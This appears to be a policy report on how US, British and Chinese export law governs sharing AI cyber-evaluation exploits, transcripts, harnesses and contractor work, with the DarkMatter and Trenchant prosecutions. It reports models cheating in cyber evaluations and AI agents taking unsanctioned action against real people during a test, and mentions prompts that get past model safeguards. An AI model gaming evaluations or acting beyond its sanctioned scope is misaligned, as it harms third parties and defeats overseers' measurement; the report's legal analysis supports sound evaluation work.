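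A flaw report raises few problems here. The 41 flaws in ExploitBench are public, and the institutes may freely share public facts about them. If a model found a new flaw, a plain description of it would not be controlled either, as BIS confirms in answer 15 of its FAQ.

Whether export controls cover the harness depends on its design. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the original evaluation of "The Last Ones" used a standard agent, a program that lets a model alternate between reasoning and action. The agent worked with Kali Linux, a free collection of hacking tools. Neither looks like unpublished software built specially to generate exploits. The evaluation also used "additional cyber-specific tooling", and a careful institute would classify those tools one by one. UK AISI has published its general testing framework, Inspect, so CAISI can download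 it without anyone sending it.

A cyber range consists mostly of targets, such as badly configured databases, and no hacking entry covers a machine merely because someone can break into it. But a range may also include other software. In one stage of "The Last Ones", the attacker exploits a command-and-control system, which hackers use to direct infected machines. If the range contains a working one, that part could fall under 4D004, or under the encryption entries if it encrypts its traffic. Scripts that carry out the whole attack automatically also need to be checked against these entries.

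The scores are the easy case, and the institutes have published the main ones anyway.

### A working browser exploit

Suppose an American model, tested at CAISI, wrote a JavaScript file that gets past V8's protections and runs a program on the target. CAISI has not published the file, and UK AISI wants a copy to confirm the result on its own machines.

The EAR apply because the file is unpublished and in the United States. The file is also intrusion software, because an exploit that reaches arbitrary code execution in *ExploitBench* has to defeat V8's protections. But BIS treats finished exploits as unlisted and confirms in answer 16 that the rule does not control sending them to a computer abroad, so CAISI can email the file to London without a license.

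BIS's clearest statement covers only machine-executable exploits. This exploit is written in JavaScript, which V8 runs directly from text, so people can read it too, and BIS could treat the file partly as exploit know-how. Even then, CAISI would need no license to send it to Britain.

UK AISI's legal position is less certain if it sends the same kind of file to CAISI, because some officials have described exploits as controlled. The institute's safest course is to register for the open general license and treat the file as if it were listed. The license covers exports of both attack software and exploit know-how to the United States, so UK AISI would not have to decide which description fits the file.

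### The transcript behind the exploit

The transcript of the same run is more revealing because it shows how the model made the exploit work. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so it would have good reason to ask for the transcript.

Entry 4E001.c probably covers all or part of such a transcript, because the Bureau of Industry and Security counts even design concepts and prototype tests as "development". Long stretches of a transcript may contain only unrelated material, such as file listings and failed attempts to start a program. The control applies to information necessary for development, so an institute could remove the passages that explain the method and send the rest as unlisted material.

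Failed runs are harder to classify. If Kimi K3 only crashed V8, the transcript may contain no exploit know-how. If it learned to read and write memory at will but never reached arbitrary code execution, the transcript could show how to build an important part of an exploit, and the definition doesn't require a finished product. The status of the transcript from Kimi K3's successful run through "The Last Ones" is also uncertain, because it depends on the methods the model used. Using a stolen password is not developing intrusion software, but writing a new exploit for one of the machines could be.

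CAISI cannot rely on the exclusion for vulnerability disclosure, because UK AISI is not responsible for repairing Chrome and Google has already fixed the flaw. The exclusion for cyber incident response does not apply, because nobody is responding to an incident. The exclusion for fundamental research does not apply either, because the institutes publish their scores but have kept this transcript secret.

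The transcript is therefore probably on the American control list, with no exclusion to remove it. CAISI may still send it to UK AISI without a license, because the Country Chart requires none for Britain. Before April 2024, CAISI would have needed a license exception, and ACE would have covered the transfer. A British scientist on secondment to CAISI may also read the transcript there without a license, because this is a deemed export to Britain. UK AISI should use the open general license to send a transcript from London to CAISI.

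The institutes could also send less data. UK AISI has published two tools for analyzing transcripts, Inspect Scout and Transect. CAISI could run them on its own computers to look for signs of cheating, then send only the findings. That would be enough for many comparisons, but not for a partner who wants to check the analysis independently.

### If an intelligence agency wants the material

If UK AISI told CAISI that it would pass an exploit-building tool to a British intelligence agency for use against real targets, ACE would not apply, because the exception requires the consent of those who run the target systems.

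For exports to Britain, however, CAISI no longer needs the ACE exception, so the exception's conditions do not bind it. The 2024 change also covers transfers within Britain, so UK AISI could pass the tool on there without an American license. The effect on covert hacking looks accidental, because BIS discussed military cooperation at length when it made the change but did not mention the consent condition.

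If the tool has controlled encryption features, the exporter needs ENC, which has the same consent condition for penetration tools. An attack tool that could otherwise go to the agency without a license may therefore need one if it has these features. ACE's condition also applies if UK AISI wants to forward the tool to an agency in Japan, because the Country Chart still requires authorization for exports there. A tool developed for military operations may fall under the ITAR, which take priority over all these rules.

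Britain's open license has no consent condition either, so export law would not stop UK AISI from sending CAISI a tool that it expected an American agency to use covertly. Because export law mostly will not keep test material out of covert operations, the institutes will need a written agreement if they want to prevent such use.

### If the institutes share access instead of files

CAISI could keep an attack tool on a server in the United States and use it against UK AISI's range in London. BIS does not treat running a tool from an American server as an export. It also says in answer 16 that the EAR cover goods, software and technology but not services, so they do not cover hacking itself. The exploits that reach the London machines leave the country but need no license. If the tool installs a copy of itself on the range, that copy is an export, but it needs no license for Britain if it is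 unencrypted.

Remote access is less useful for keeping know-how within a country. If a scientist in London opens the transcript on a screen connected to an American server, the information has left the United States just as it would have by email. Similarly, if UK AISI gave CAISI an account on its system, it would still export exploit know-how when someone in Maryland read the material.

Access also brings a technical risk. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. It did not indicate that Kimi K3 was involved. An institute that lets a partner's agent into its range should therefore check that the agent cannot reach the public internet, where it could attack people or organisations that had not consented to the exercise.

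### If the benchmark is public or the flaw is new

ExploitBench is public, so each institute can obtain the published tasks and scoring software without relying on the other. The exemptions for published material cover those files but not the unpublished output a model produces from them, such as a new exploit for an old V8 flaw and its transcript.

Publishing the benchmark can make sharing exploits less necessary. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, TechInformed reports, so CAISI and UK AISI can each run the model on the same tasks in their own country and compare scores. Their runs will differ somewhat, but neither institute has to send the other an exploit to find out what Kimi K3 can do.

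An exploit is more dangerous if the flaw it uses is unpatched, but that doesn't put it on the American control list. In answer 15, BIS treats zero-day exploits like any others. CAISI could lawfully send UK AISI an exploit for a Chrome flaw that Google doesn't know about, even though a leak would put Chrome users at risk.

CAISI may explain the whole method to Google's engineers in any country as vulnerability disclosure, because they can repair the flaw. The same exclusion would cover UK AISI only if it were helping to coordinate the repair. BIS describes a related case in answer 32, in which a penetration tester discovers exploit know-how during an incident and gives it to the client so that the client can fix the problem. That client has a repair to make, unlike an institute that only wants to improve its benchmark.

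The law allows the exchange either way, so the order is a matter of judgment. Reporting the flaw to Google first, and giving the partner institute only a description until a patch is available, would cause little difficulty in most joint tests. A partner may have a good reason to ask for the exploit sooner, for example if a national cyber agency needs to know whether criminals could already use the flaw.

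### What records a careful institute would keep

An institute may have to defend these decisions long after the test. Under both the American and British lists, the government keeps the right to check whether exporters who relied on the exclusions met their terms, and Britain's open license has its own record-keeping rule. BIS's questions about training, including who receives the material and what they will do with it, are also useful for other exchanges.

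For each exploit, transcript or tool that it sends, an institute would do well to record:

- the exact file, with a digital fingerprint to show that nobody changed it later;
- the model and harness that produced it, and the country where the server was, because these can affect which country's law applies;
- the entry chosen, the reasons for choosing it and the date of the Country Chart or FAQ consulted;
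- whether the flaw was public and patched at the time, and when the institute told the maintainer if it was not;
- the people who will have access, the agreed purpose and any promise not to pass the file on;
- any developer's contract that limits sharing, and the British license registration if the file left Britain.

The institute should also record what it removed from a transcript before sending it, since an auditor who sees only the original may think the institute sent the exploit method too. A published file needs less paperwork, but a dated copy of the public page can prove that the file was already public when the institute sent it. None of this has to delay a joint test if the person who exports the file fills in the record at the same time.

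## Sharing test material among many countries, and with China

In the Kimi K3 test, UK AISI and CAISI had only two countries' export laws to follow. A test with nine or ten participants involves many more, and an institute may be free to send a file to some partners but not to others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the group most likely to face this problem. It was still called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in mid-2025. Its founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

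### The network's test of AI agents

The network published a first account of its third joint exercise, which tested AI agents, when it met in Vancouver in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account and lists participants from every founding member except the United States. Japan AISI counts ten participating countries in its notice, but it may have counted the network's members instead.

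One strand of the exercise dealt with cybersecurity, and the other with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. UK AISI led the cyber strand. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), three members, including the EU AI Office, ran the tests in that strand. The institutes cared more about how to test agents than about the scores, and their report includes separate analyses of prompt variations and of bugs in the virtual machines.

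Researchers who study testing methods need sensitive files. An outside institute can hardly tell whether a faulty machine caused an agent to fail without seeing the transcript, and perhaps the machine as well.

The fraud and leakage strand, which Singapore led, shows how the members divided the work. It used 158 tasks, most of them from public benchmarks. France contributed tasks from one benchmark, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on phishing, impersonation and similar fraud. Participants translated the tasks and tools into eight languages. Singapore then ran the tests on its own software, Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company), and sent the other participants guides for judging the results. Native speakers checked what the agents had done in their languages. France and South Korea also ran their own variations.

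Hardly any of this material would have needed an export license. The tools only simulated sending money or retrieving a chat history, and a phishing task does not contain instructions for defeating a computer's protections. Seah and colleagues also identify the four models only by letter.

The same division of work would be harder with real exploits. If one institute ran every model on ExploitBench and sent the transcripts to eight partners for checking, it would be exporting exploit know-how to eight places and would need a legal basis for each.

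### Where American and British institutes may send exploit know-how

The table shows what CAISI and UK AISI could send to the other members. It covers unpublished exploit know-how and attack tools without controlled encryption, provided the recipient will use them only on its own test systems.

| Member | In Wassenaar? | US Country Group | Can CAISI send them without a license? | Does Britain's open license cover both? |
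|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | A:1 to A:5 | Yes, and it does not need ACE | Yes |
| Britain | Yes | A:1 to A:5 | Yes, and it does not need ACE | Not applicable |
| Canada | Yes | A:1 to A:5 | Yes, and it does not need ACE | Yes |
| European Union (AI Office) | Not a state; Belgium is a member | Belgium: A:1 to A:5 | Yes, under ACE | Yes |
| France | Yes | A:1 to A:5 | Yes, under ACE | Yes |
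| Japan | Yes | A:1 to A:5 | Yes, under ACE | Yes |
| Kenya | No | B only | Yes, under ACE | No |
| Singapore | No | A:6 | Yes, under ACE | No |
| South Korea | Yes | A:1 to A:5 | Yes, under ACE | No |

The country groups come from the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). No member of the network has moved into Group D since that edition.

Membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement does not affect whether a country's government can receive hacking tools under License Exception ACE. Russia is a member, but its government cannot receive them because Russia is in all five subgroups of Group D. Kenya and Singapore are not members, and their governments can receive them.

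The AI Office is a special case because it belongs to no single country. The eCFR lists international governmental organizations among government end users, but ACE bars government end users only if they are "of" a Group D country. Until Cyprus left Group D, a cautious lawyer could have asked whether the AI Office was partly Cypriot, since it acts for all EU members.

The American rules are the most permissive in the network, but the United States was not listed as a participant in 2025. UK AISI led the cyber strand, and it would have needed individual licenses to send exploit know-how to South Korea, Singapore or Kenya. If CAISI had led a strand like this one, it could have sent the same material to every participant without applying for a license.

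### What Singapore and Kenya control themselves

Singapore has had a licensing law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, since 2003. It covers electronic transfers of software and technology as well as goods. The government bases its dual-use list on the EU's, so the hacking entries probably apply when Singapore's institute sends a tool or a write-up abroad, even though the country has no vote in Wassenaar.

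Kenya appears to have no comparable list of dual-use software. Its Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 makes it an offense to supply programs designed mainly for computer crime, but that rule depends on the program's purpose and applies within the country as well as across its borders. A Kenyan institute can probably send a partner its own exploit write-up without an export license, but Kenyan officials would have little legal basis for stopping a careless transfer.

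### Passing American material on

American law fills part of that gap, because American material stays under the EAR after it arrives in Nairobi. ACE also covers reexports and transfers within a country, on the same terms as the original export. The Kenyan institute could forward an American exploit write-up to a government institute in Uganda, because Uganda is outside Group D. It could also send the write-up to a private company in Egypt, but it would need an American license to send it to an Egyptian ministry, because Egypt is in D:3 and D:4. In most cases it would need a license to send it even to a private company in Somalia, which is under a US arms embargo and so in D:5.

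The same restrictions apply to transfers within a country. ACE would not permit Singapore's institute to give an American attack tool to another Singaporean agency for covert operations.

Joint work makes these limits hard to apply because participants combine their files. Suppose a harness contains an American exploit generator, a French set of tasks and Korean translations. The American part still counts as American wherever it is shared on its own. The combined program generally comes under American rules if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value, but software that a government institute gives away is hard to value. The simplest remedy is to keep each country's contribution in a separate folder with a note on its origin.

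### Reporting a flaw to a Chinese company

No Chinese body took part in the network's exercise, but Chinese companies make some of the models and much of the software that testers examine. China is in country groups D:1, D:3, D:4 and D:5, so an American tester may use ACE to report a flaw to a private Chinese vendor but not to send controlled items to a Chinese government body. Public universities probably count as government bodies, like other state-run research institutions.

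Chinese law leaves companies less separate from the government than they appear. Under rules in force since September 2021, makers of network products must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. A tester who warns a Chinese vendor about a flaw should therefore expect the ministry to learn of it soon.

This does not make the warning unlawful. The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure lets the vendor repeat the know-how to the ministry, but ACE does not let the vendor hand over an attack tool that came with the warning. Under the Chinese rules, the vendor's report should cover the affected product, the flaw's technical features and its likely effects. The rules do not mention tools. A tester would still be wise to leave the tool out of the warning unless the vendor needs it to reproduce the flaw.

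Some Chinese companies are also on the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign parties subject to extra license requirements. In January 2025 BIS added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. Exporters need a license to send a listed company anything subject to the EAR, and the usual exceptions do not apply. The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure does not lift this requirement, because it removes know-how from only one entry on the control list, not from the regulations as a whole. While Z.ai is listed, a tester who discovers how to exploit a flaw in its software may have to publish the details or apply for a license to share them with the company.

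### When the flaw is in the model

It is less clear whether vulnerability disclosure covers evidence that a Chinese model writes exploits. None of BIS's 34 answers deals with a flaw in an AI model. Moonshot is plainly responsible for fixing Kimi K3, and it could train the next version to refuse such requests, but the ability to write exploits may not count as a vulnerability.

A way around a model's safeguards is probably a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, because it lets a user defeat a protection the developer built. The argument for calling Kimi K3's behavior a vulnerability is weaker, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. A model that does what the user asks is working as its developer left it, even if leaving it that way may have been unwise.

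The stronger objection is that a transcript of a model breaking into V8 describes a flaw in Google's software, which Moonshot cannot repair. Moonshot does not need working details of memory corruption to teach its model to refuse, though the tester could fairly reply that Moonshot needs the whole transcript to see where the model should have stopped. BIS would have good grounds to treat the memory-corruption details as ordinary exploit know-how, which requires a license to share with a private company in China.

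Most of the useful evidence is not export-controlled. A tester can send Moonshot the scores, the share of requests the model refused and the names of the benchmark tasks. Moonshot has the model and ExploitBench is public, so Moonshot can repeat the test and produce its own transcripts. A prompt that gets past the safeguards is also unlikely to count as exploit know-how, since it shows how to get a model to comply, not how to break into a computer. The case for sending Moonshot transcripts from the American models in the same comparison is weaker, because Moonshot cannot fix those models and could train its own on their output.

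### Announcement No. 48

China controls exports of some technology too. In July 2026 Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese AI models, according to Reuters. FDD's *Beijing Grapples with Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compared these possible controls with the American order against Anthropic. On October 16 商务部 (the Ministry of Commerce, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until November 15.

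The draft has no effect until the ministries adopt it, but a temporary duty to register began on the day of the announcement. Anyone in China who exports one of the 40 technologies must first register the transfer on the Ministry of Commerce's website if it involves:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property;
- licensing technology in China for use abroad;
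- a change that makes a foreign party the owner or actual controller of the technology;
- any other situation that the ministry specifies.

The exporter has to state who will receive the technology, in which country, what it is for and how much the deal is worth. The requirement also covers transfers already under way on October 16. The announcement requires registration and does not mention approval. In answers to reporters published by 凤凰网 (Phoenix, 2026), the ministry said the purpose is to learn about demand for these exports, manage them better and prevent potential risks.

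A recent dispute is an example of the third situation. In the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, 荣 (Rong, 2026) describes how the AI agent company Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. Rong writes that the case helped push the government toward formal controls on AI exports.

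For testers, the duty is narrower than an American export control in one way. Under the EAR, emailing a file abroad is an export even if no one sells or licenses it. A Chinese laboratory that lets a British institute use an unpublished hacking harness is probably licensing it for use abroad, but a laboratory that only shows a colleague an exploit write-up may not be doing any of the first three things on the list.

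### The two cyber entries

The draft would prohibit exports of technology for "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation", where mutation means altering code, typically so that defenders fail to recognize it. A separate entry would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, so exporters would need a license. A ministry spokesperson explained both entries in 新华网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua. The spokesperson warned that non-state groups or hostile organizations could use code-generation technology to attack critical infrastructure, defense or government systems.

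The spokesperson said that most entries in the draft set technical thresholds, but did not give any for the two cyber entries. Rong reports the thresholds for general models and agents. A large model would need an export license if it meets any of three tests: at least 10^26 computing operations, at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), or a place among the world's ten most capable models. An agent that meets accuracy targets could also need a license if it can plan a chain of at least 20 subtasks, coordinate at least 60 other agents, or choose among at least 200 outside tools. An agent that can plan all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" might therefore need a license even if nobody designed it for hacking.

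These thresholds would have little effect on tests of Chinese models as long as the developers publish the weights. The announcement exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Rong expects the exemption to cover Kimi K3, despite its more than 2 trillion parameters. It should also cover GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The proposals also exclude access through application programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), so they would not restrict the use of a closed Chinese model over the internet. In the United States, the June order against Anthropic left open whether export controls cover such access.

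A foreign institute would find it harder to install an unpublished restricted model on its own computers. Xinhua quotes the spokesperson as saying that local deployment abroad counts as an export of technology. The developer could get an automatic license in lower-risk cases, such as deployment on its own cloud servers abroad. That suggests a practical way to run a joint test, in which the Chinese developer keeps the model on a server it runs and the foreign testers send their tasks there.

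Like Wassenaar's, China's draft cyber entries control the means of generating attack code. The spokesperson also said that the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies. An exploit from an AI system could count as such a product, although the spokesperson was probably thinking of solar panels and medicines. Wassenaar similarly leaves finished intrusion software off its list. But China would go further by requiring a license for AI systems that find flaws, while Wassenaar and the United States do not control ordinary flaw-finding tools. A Chinese university would need a license to lend UK AISI an unpublished AI flaw-finder, unless the draft's final thresholds exclude the tool.

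The spokesperson promised automatic licenses for open-source releases, joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards. The licenses would help with restricted technology such as flaw-finding. They presumably would not help with a system for generating malicious code, because the catalogue prohibits such systems rather than restricting them. The prohibition could cover a harness built to measure whether models write working exploits, because the entry's wording, like Wassenaar's, does not refer to the user's intent.

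The ministries do not appear to have adopted the revised catalogue by early December 2026, three weeks after comments closed. If they have not, both cyber entries remain proposals, and a Chinese exporter of either technology only has to register.

Even if the catalogue takes effect as drafted, China and the United States could still warn each other about an attack. They have made progress on a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). A warning that an AI agent has broken into Chinese hospitals contains no exploit know-how, so American export law would not stop CAISI from sending it to Beijing. If the Chinese agency leading the response also needed to know how the exploit worked, the exclusion for cyber incident response would cover the explanation, but not an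 attack tool for testing the repair.

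## Contractors, foreign staff and military hacking tools

AI laboratories and government institutes also hire private firms to test models. The firms write hacking tasks, build cyber ranges and try to get past a model's safeguards, often before its release. Irregular, a company with Israeli roots, ran the test of GPT-6 Astra that produced the phone exploit described earlier. Laboratories also hire outside firms to test for biological risks. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) names Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights.

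The laboratory may send the firm a harness and write-ups of earlier exploits, and the firm sends back new exploits and a report. If some of the firm's engineers are in another country, sending them files from its American office is also an export.

### An Israeli contractor

Suppose a laboratory in California hires a private company in Tel Aviv to test its next model. The laboratory wants to send the company a harness built only to produce exploits, which may fall under 4D004, and unpublished write-ups that fall under 4E001.c. It also wants to send compiled exploits, which BIS treats as unlisted.

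The harness and the write-ups need authorization, which License Exception ACE provides. Israel is in Country Group D, but ACE restricts private recipients only in D:1 and D:5, and Soliman and colleagues list Israel among the countries outside those limits. The laboratory therefore doesn't have to apply for a license unless it has reason to expect unauthorized use. A harness with controlled encryption would need License Exception ENC instead.

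If the Israeli defense ministry hires the same company to run the same test, and the company asks the laboratory for the same files, the laboratory needs a license to share the harness and the write-ups. The company is a government end user because it is acting on behalf of a Group D government. The narrow allowance for Israel's response team, police and courts does not apply.

| Whom the Tel Aviv company works for | How the laboratory can send the harness and write-ups |
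|---|---|
| The laboratory | ACE |
| UK AISI | Probably ACE, because Britain is outside Group D |
| The laboratory, which knows that the files will go on to the ministry | License |
| The ministry | License |

Many companies will be harder to classify because they have private and government clients at the same time. The words "acting on behalf of" suggest that the company's role in the particular project matters, not its whole client list. But in its answer on training, BIS treats technical experts as government end users when they accompany officials they are known to advise. The answer doesn't cover one of those experts coming alone for a private client. A cautious laboratory would ask for a team with no current government work, or apply for a license.

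The laboratory could also keep the harness on its own server and let the contractor run it from Tel Aviv. That probably avoids exporting the harness, but the write-ups would still need authorization if the contractor's engineers read them on their screens.

UK AISI would need an individual British license to send the contractor any of its own listed harnesses or write-ups, because Britain's open general license doesn't cover exports to Israel. Israeli export law applies to whatever the contractor sends back.

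### Foreign staff on an American team

A firm that does all its work in the United States still has to consider its employees' nationalities because of the deemed-export rule. A British engineer needs no authorization to see exploit know-how or the source code of attack tools. An Israeli or Chinese engineer can see them under ACE, unless the engineer is acting for their home government. An Iranian engineer on a work visa needs a license.

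The rule's exemption for object code is of limited help to testers because they often write harnesses in Python, and Python programs usually run from source code.

AI testing adds a difficulty that ordinary engineering firms rarely have. The firm cannot know before a run whether the model will produce a controlled method, so it has to decide in advance who may read the transcript.

Firms usually handle this with a technology control plan, a written set of rules that lists the controlled material, the people who may open it and the authorization each person relies on. The plan also sets out practical safeguards, such as separate folders, access logs and locked rooms, and what happens when someone changes projects or leaves. In an AI test, the plan should also cover shared code repositories and chat channels, since engineers tend to paste interesting parts of a transcript there.

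The plan helps the firm stay within the permissions it has and prove later that it did, but it does not itself give anyone permission to see controlled material. After the June 2026 order, which barred Anthropic's foreign staff from two models within hours, a sensible plan would also include a way to cut off access by nationality the same day.

### The same problem in biology

Biosecurity testers have fewer exceptions. Many of the leading experts are foreign, and showing one of them a model's unpublished instructions for making a toxin can be a deemed export, even in an office in San Francisco. Bloomfield and colleagues write that a license can take a month or more, while competition pushes AI laboratories to finish their tests in weeks. A laboratory can then delay the model's release, use only American testers, or risk a penalty.

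The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require no license for sharing some biological know-how with experts from the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons. Sharing it with most other foreign experts requires a license. Hacking testers can work with a wider range of foreign colleagues without one, because the license exception for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) also covers Israelis and Chinese.

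The US arms rules have some exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these don't cover information about biological agents, so a laboratory may need the State Department's approval to discuss with a British scientist how an AI model would weaponize anthrax. The EAR also forbid Americans anywhere to provide a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think that good-faith testing should not count as such a service, but they want BIS to say so.

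Their main evidence that the rules hinder safety testing is OpenAI's October 2025 submission to the White House, which listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". They do not name a test that a laboratory canceled or narrowed. OpenAI asked for general authorizations to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but not for hacking, perhaps because ACE already permits much of what the company wanted.

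The article proposes an exception for approved organizations that screen their staff, use experts from low-risk countries, keep records and undergo audits. A similar exception for hacking tests would make little difference to a private contractor in Tel Aviv, but it could help a government laboratory there, which ACE excludes, and testers whose tools fall under the arms rules.

### When the arms rules take over

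The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Items on the ITAR's US Munitions List are outside the EAR, so ACE does not apply to them and nearly every export needs the department's approval. BIS warns in answer 9 that "military offensive cyberspace exploits may be defense articles" under Category XI of that list. The warning directly follows the statement that finished exploits are unlisted, so exporters cannot rely on that statement alone.

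Category XI covers military electronics. The current text in the eCFR has three paragraphs that could apply to a hacking test:

- Paragraph (b) covers electronic systems, equipment or software "specially designed for intelligence purposes" that collect, monitor or exploit the electromagnetic spectrum, or produce information from it.
- Paragraph (a)(7) covers electronic systems still in development that the Defense Department funds. A system escapes this paragraph if the contract identifies it as being for both civil and military use.
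- Paragraph (c)(19) covers systems that are classified or that someone is developing with classified information.

Paragraph (b) covers more than the radio eavesdropping its wording suggests. It applies "regardless of transmission medium", and the State Department has used it for systems that hack phones. The word "software" is in it only because of a temporary change first made in July 2015. In August, the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) extended that change to August 30, 2028. Exporters would probably gain little if it lapsed, because the department maintains that the older wording already covered intelligence-analysis software.

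Purpose matters in paragraph (b) in a way it doesn't in 4D004. An exploit that a model wrote for a public benchmark is a poor fit because nobody designed it for intelligence work. If an intelligence agency pays a contractor to adapt the same exploit to collect messages from phones, the result could be a defense article. The risk is higher for a testing firm that also sells to the military and reuses code across the two businesses. The firm can ask the State Department for a "commodity jurisdiction" determination, a ruling on which set of rules applies.

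The ITAR also control assistance, which the EAR mostly do not. Under the eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service*, a defense service includes helping or training foreign persons, in the United States or abroad, to design, develop, test, operate or use defense articles. An American engineer in Abu Dhabi can therefore break the law by giving advice in a meeting, without sending a file. Advice about a tool that is not a defense article is usually not a defense service, although the definition separately covers some military training.

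In July 2024 the State Department proposed a new definition that would cover more cyber and intelligence services. The law firm ArentFox Schiff called help with foreign governments' intelligence activities "a murky area" under the existing definition, which was still in force on June 8, 2026.

### DarkMatter

The best-known American case about hacking as a defense service involves Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, three former members of the US military. Baier and Adams had also worked in US intelligence. All three worked at CyberPoint, an American company that had the State Department's approval to provide hacking services to the United Arab Emirates. Around the start of 2016 they moved to DarkMatter, an Emirati competitor that had taken over the work. According to the State Department's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023), CyberPoint warned Baier that he would need his own approval,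 but he never applied for it.

According to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, DarkMatter paid an American company about $750,000 in May 2016 for an exploit that broke into phones without any action by the owner. As delivered, the exploit triggered a visible notification on the phone and collected no data by itself. The team added malware and ways to hide the source of the attack, and called the system KARMA. Later that year it bought a stronger exploit for KARMA 2, in a package costing over $1.3 million. KARMA 2 succeeded in 90 to 95 percent of attempts until the phone's maker updated its software.

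In August 2019 the State Department advised the FBI that both systems fell under Category XI(b) and that helping foreigners build or run them was a defense service. The opinion concerned the finished systems and did not settle whether the exploits were defense articles when the American sellers delivered them. This is the question that matters most to a firm that sells or shares only exploits.

In September 2021 prosecutors charged the men with conspiracy to violate the arms export law and the ITAR, and with conspiracy to commit computer fraud and access device fraud. Prosecutors agreed to drop both charges after three years if the men kept to the agreement. Baier had to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, and none of them may seek a US security clearance again. In 2022 Baier settled a civil charge with the State Department, without admitting or denying it, and accepted a three-year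 ban from ITAR business.

In *Prosecuting Project Raven* (2021), Van Grack, a former national security prosecutor, and Folio write that the Justice Department had never before charged hacking as an ITAR violation. They attribute the lenient outcome to the difficulty of proving willfulness, since some of the troubling work had reportedly begun under CyberPoint's approval and many colleagues had done the same things. They expected harsher treatment in the next case. They also thought the State Department's silence might mean that mild civil settlements were no longer available, but the settlement with Baier a year later was fairly mild.

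### Trenchant

Peter Williams, an Australian, ran Trenchant, a unit of the American defense contractor L3Harris that sells exploits to the United States and close allies. From 2022 to 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* identifies the broker as Operation Zero and reports that Williams copied the code from the company's networks in Washington and Sydney onto a portable drive.

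Williams pleaded guilty on October 29, 2025, to two counts of theft of trade secrets, each with a maximum sentence of ten years, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. On February 24, 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods, according to the department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The court later added $10 million in restitution, less than a third of what prosecutors wanted, Zero Day reports.

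Neither count was an export charge, even though Williams had sent American hacking tools to Russia and a lawyer from the department's export control section worked on the case. The department has not explained why. Theft of trade secrets was probably easier to prove, because prosecutors did not have to establish in open court which control list covered each tool. BIS's view that finished exploits are unlisted would also have made an export charge awkward to bring. Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified "commercial products", an argument that might have mattered more in a dispute over the arms list.

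Prosecutors did not use the 2021 hacking entries in either case. The entries took effect in March 2022, too late for the DarkMatter case, where the conduct ended in 2019, but before Williams made his first sale in April 2022. Prosecutors relied instead on computer fraud and trade secret law and, where the defendants had run a complete spying system for a foreign government, on the ITAR. On the day Williams was sentenced, the Treasury also imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner under a law against the theft of American intellectual property. The government had never used that law before.

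Two cases are too few to show a policy, and both involved people who had good reason to know better. A testing firm that sends a transcript to the wrong engineer is more likely to face a civil case. Van Grack and Folio note that the State Department does not have to prove willfulness in a civil case, and that the maximum penalty in 2022 was about $1.27 million per violation.

### Contract terms for a careful tester

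A contract cannot replace a license, but it can settle who must obtain one and bring out facts that the sender has no other way to learn. A careful laboratory or institute would include these terms:

- **Government ties.** The contractor states whether it acts for any government on the project, and whether a government owns part of it. It reports any change before it receives more files.
- **People and places.** Only named staff may open controlled material, from agreed countries. The contractor discloses their relevant citizenships and any current government work, including reserve duty in a military cyber unit, and does not subcontract without written consent.
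- **Permitted targets.** The contractor uses the material only on listed systems whose owners have agreed to the test.
- **Classification.** One party classifies each harness, exploit and write-up before it crosses a border, and the contract says which party applies for any license.
- **Military work.** The contractor keeps classified and defense-funded code out of the project. If anyone suspects that a tool is a defense article, work on it and discussion of it with foreign staff stop until a lawyer or the State Department has answered.
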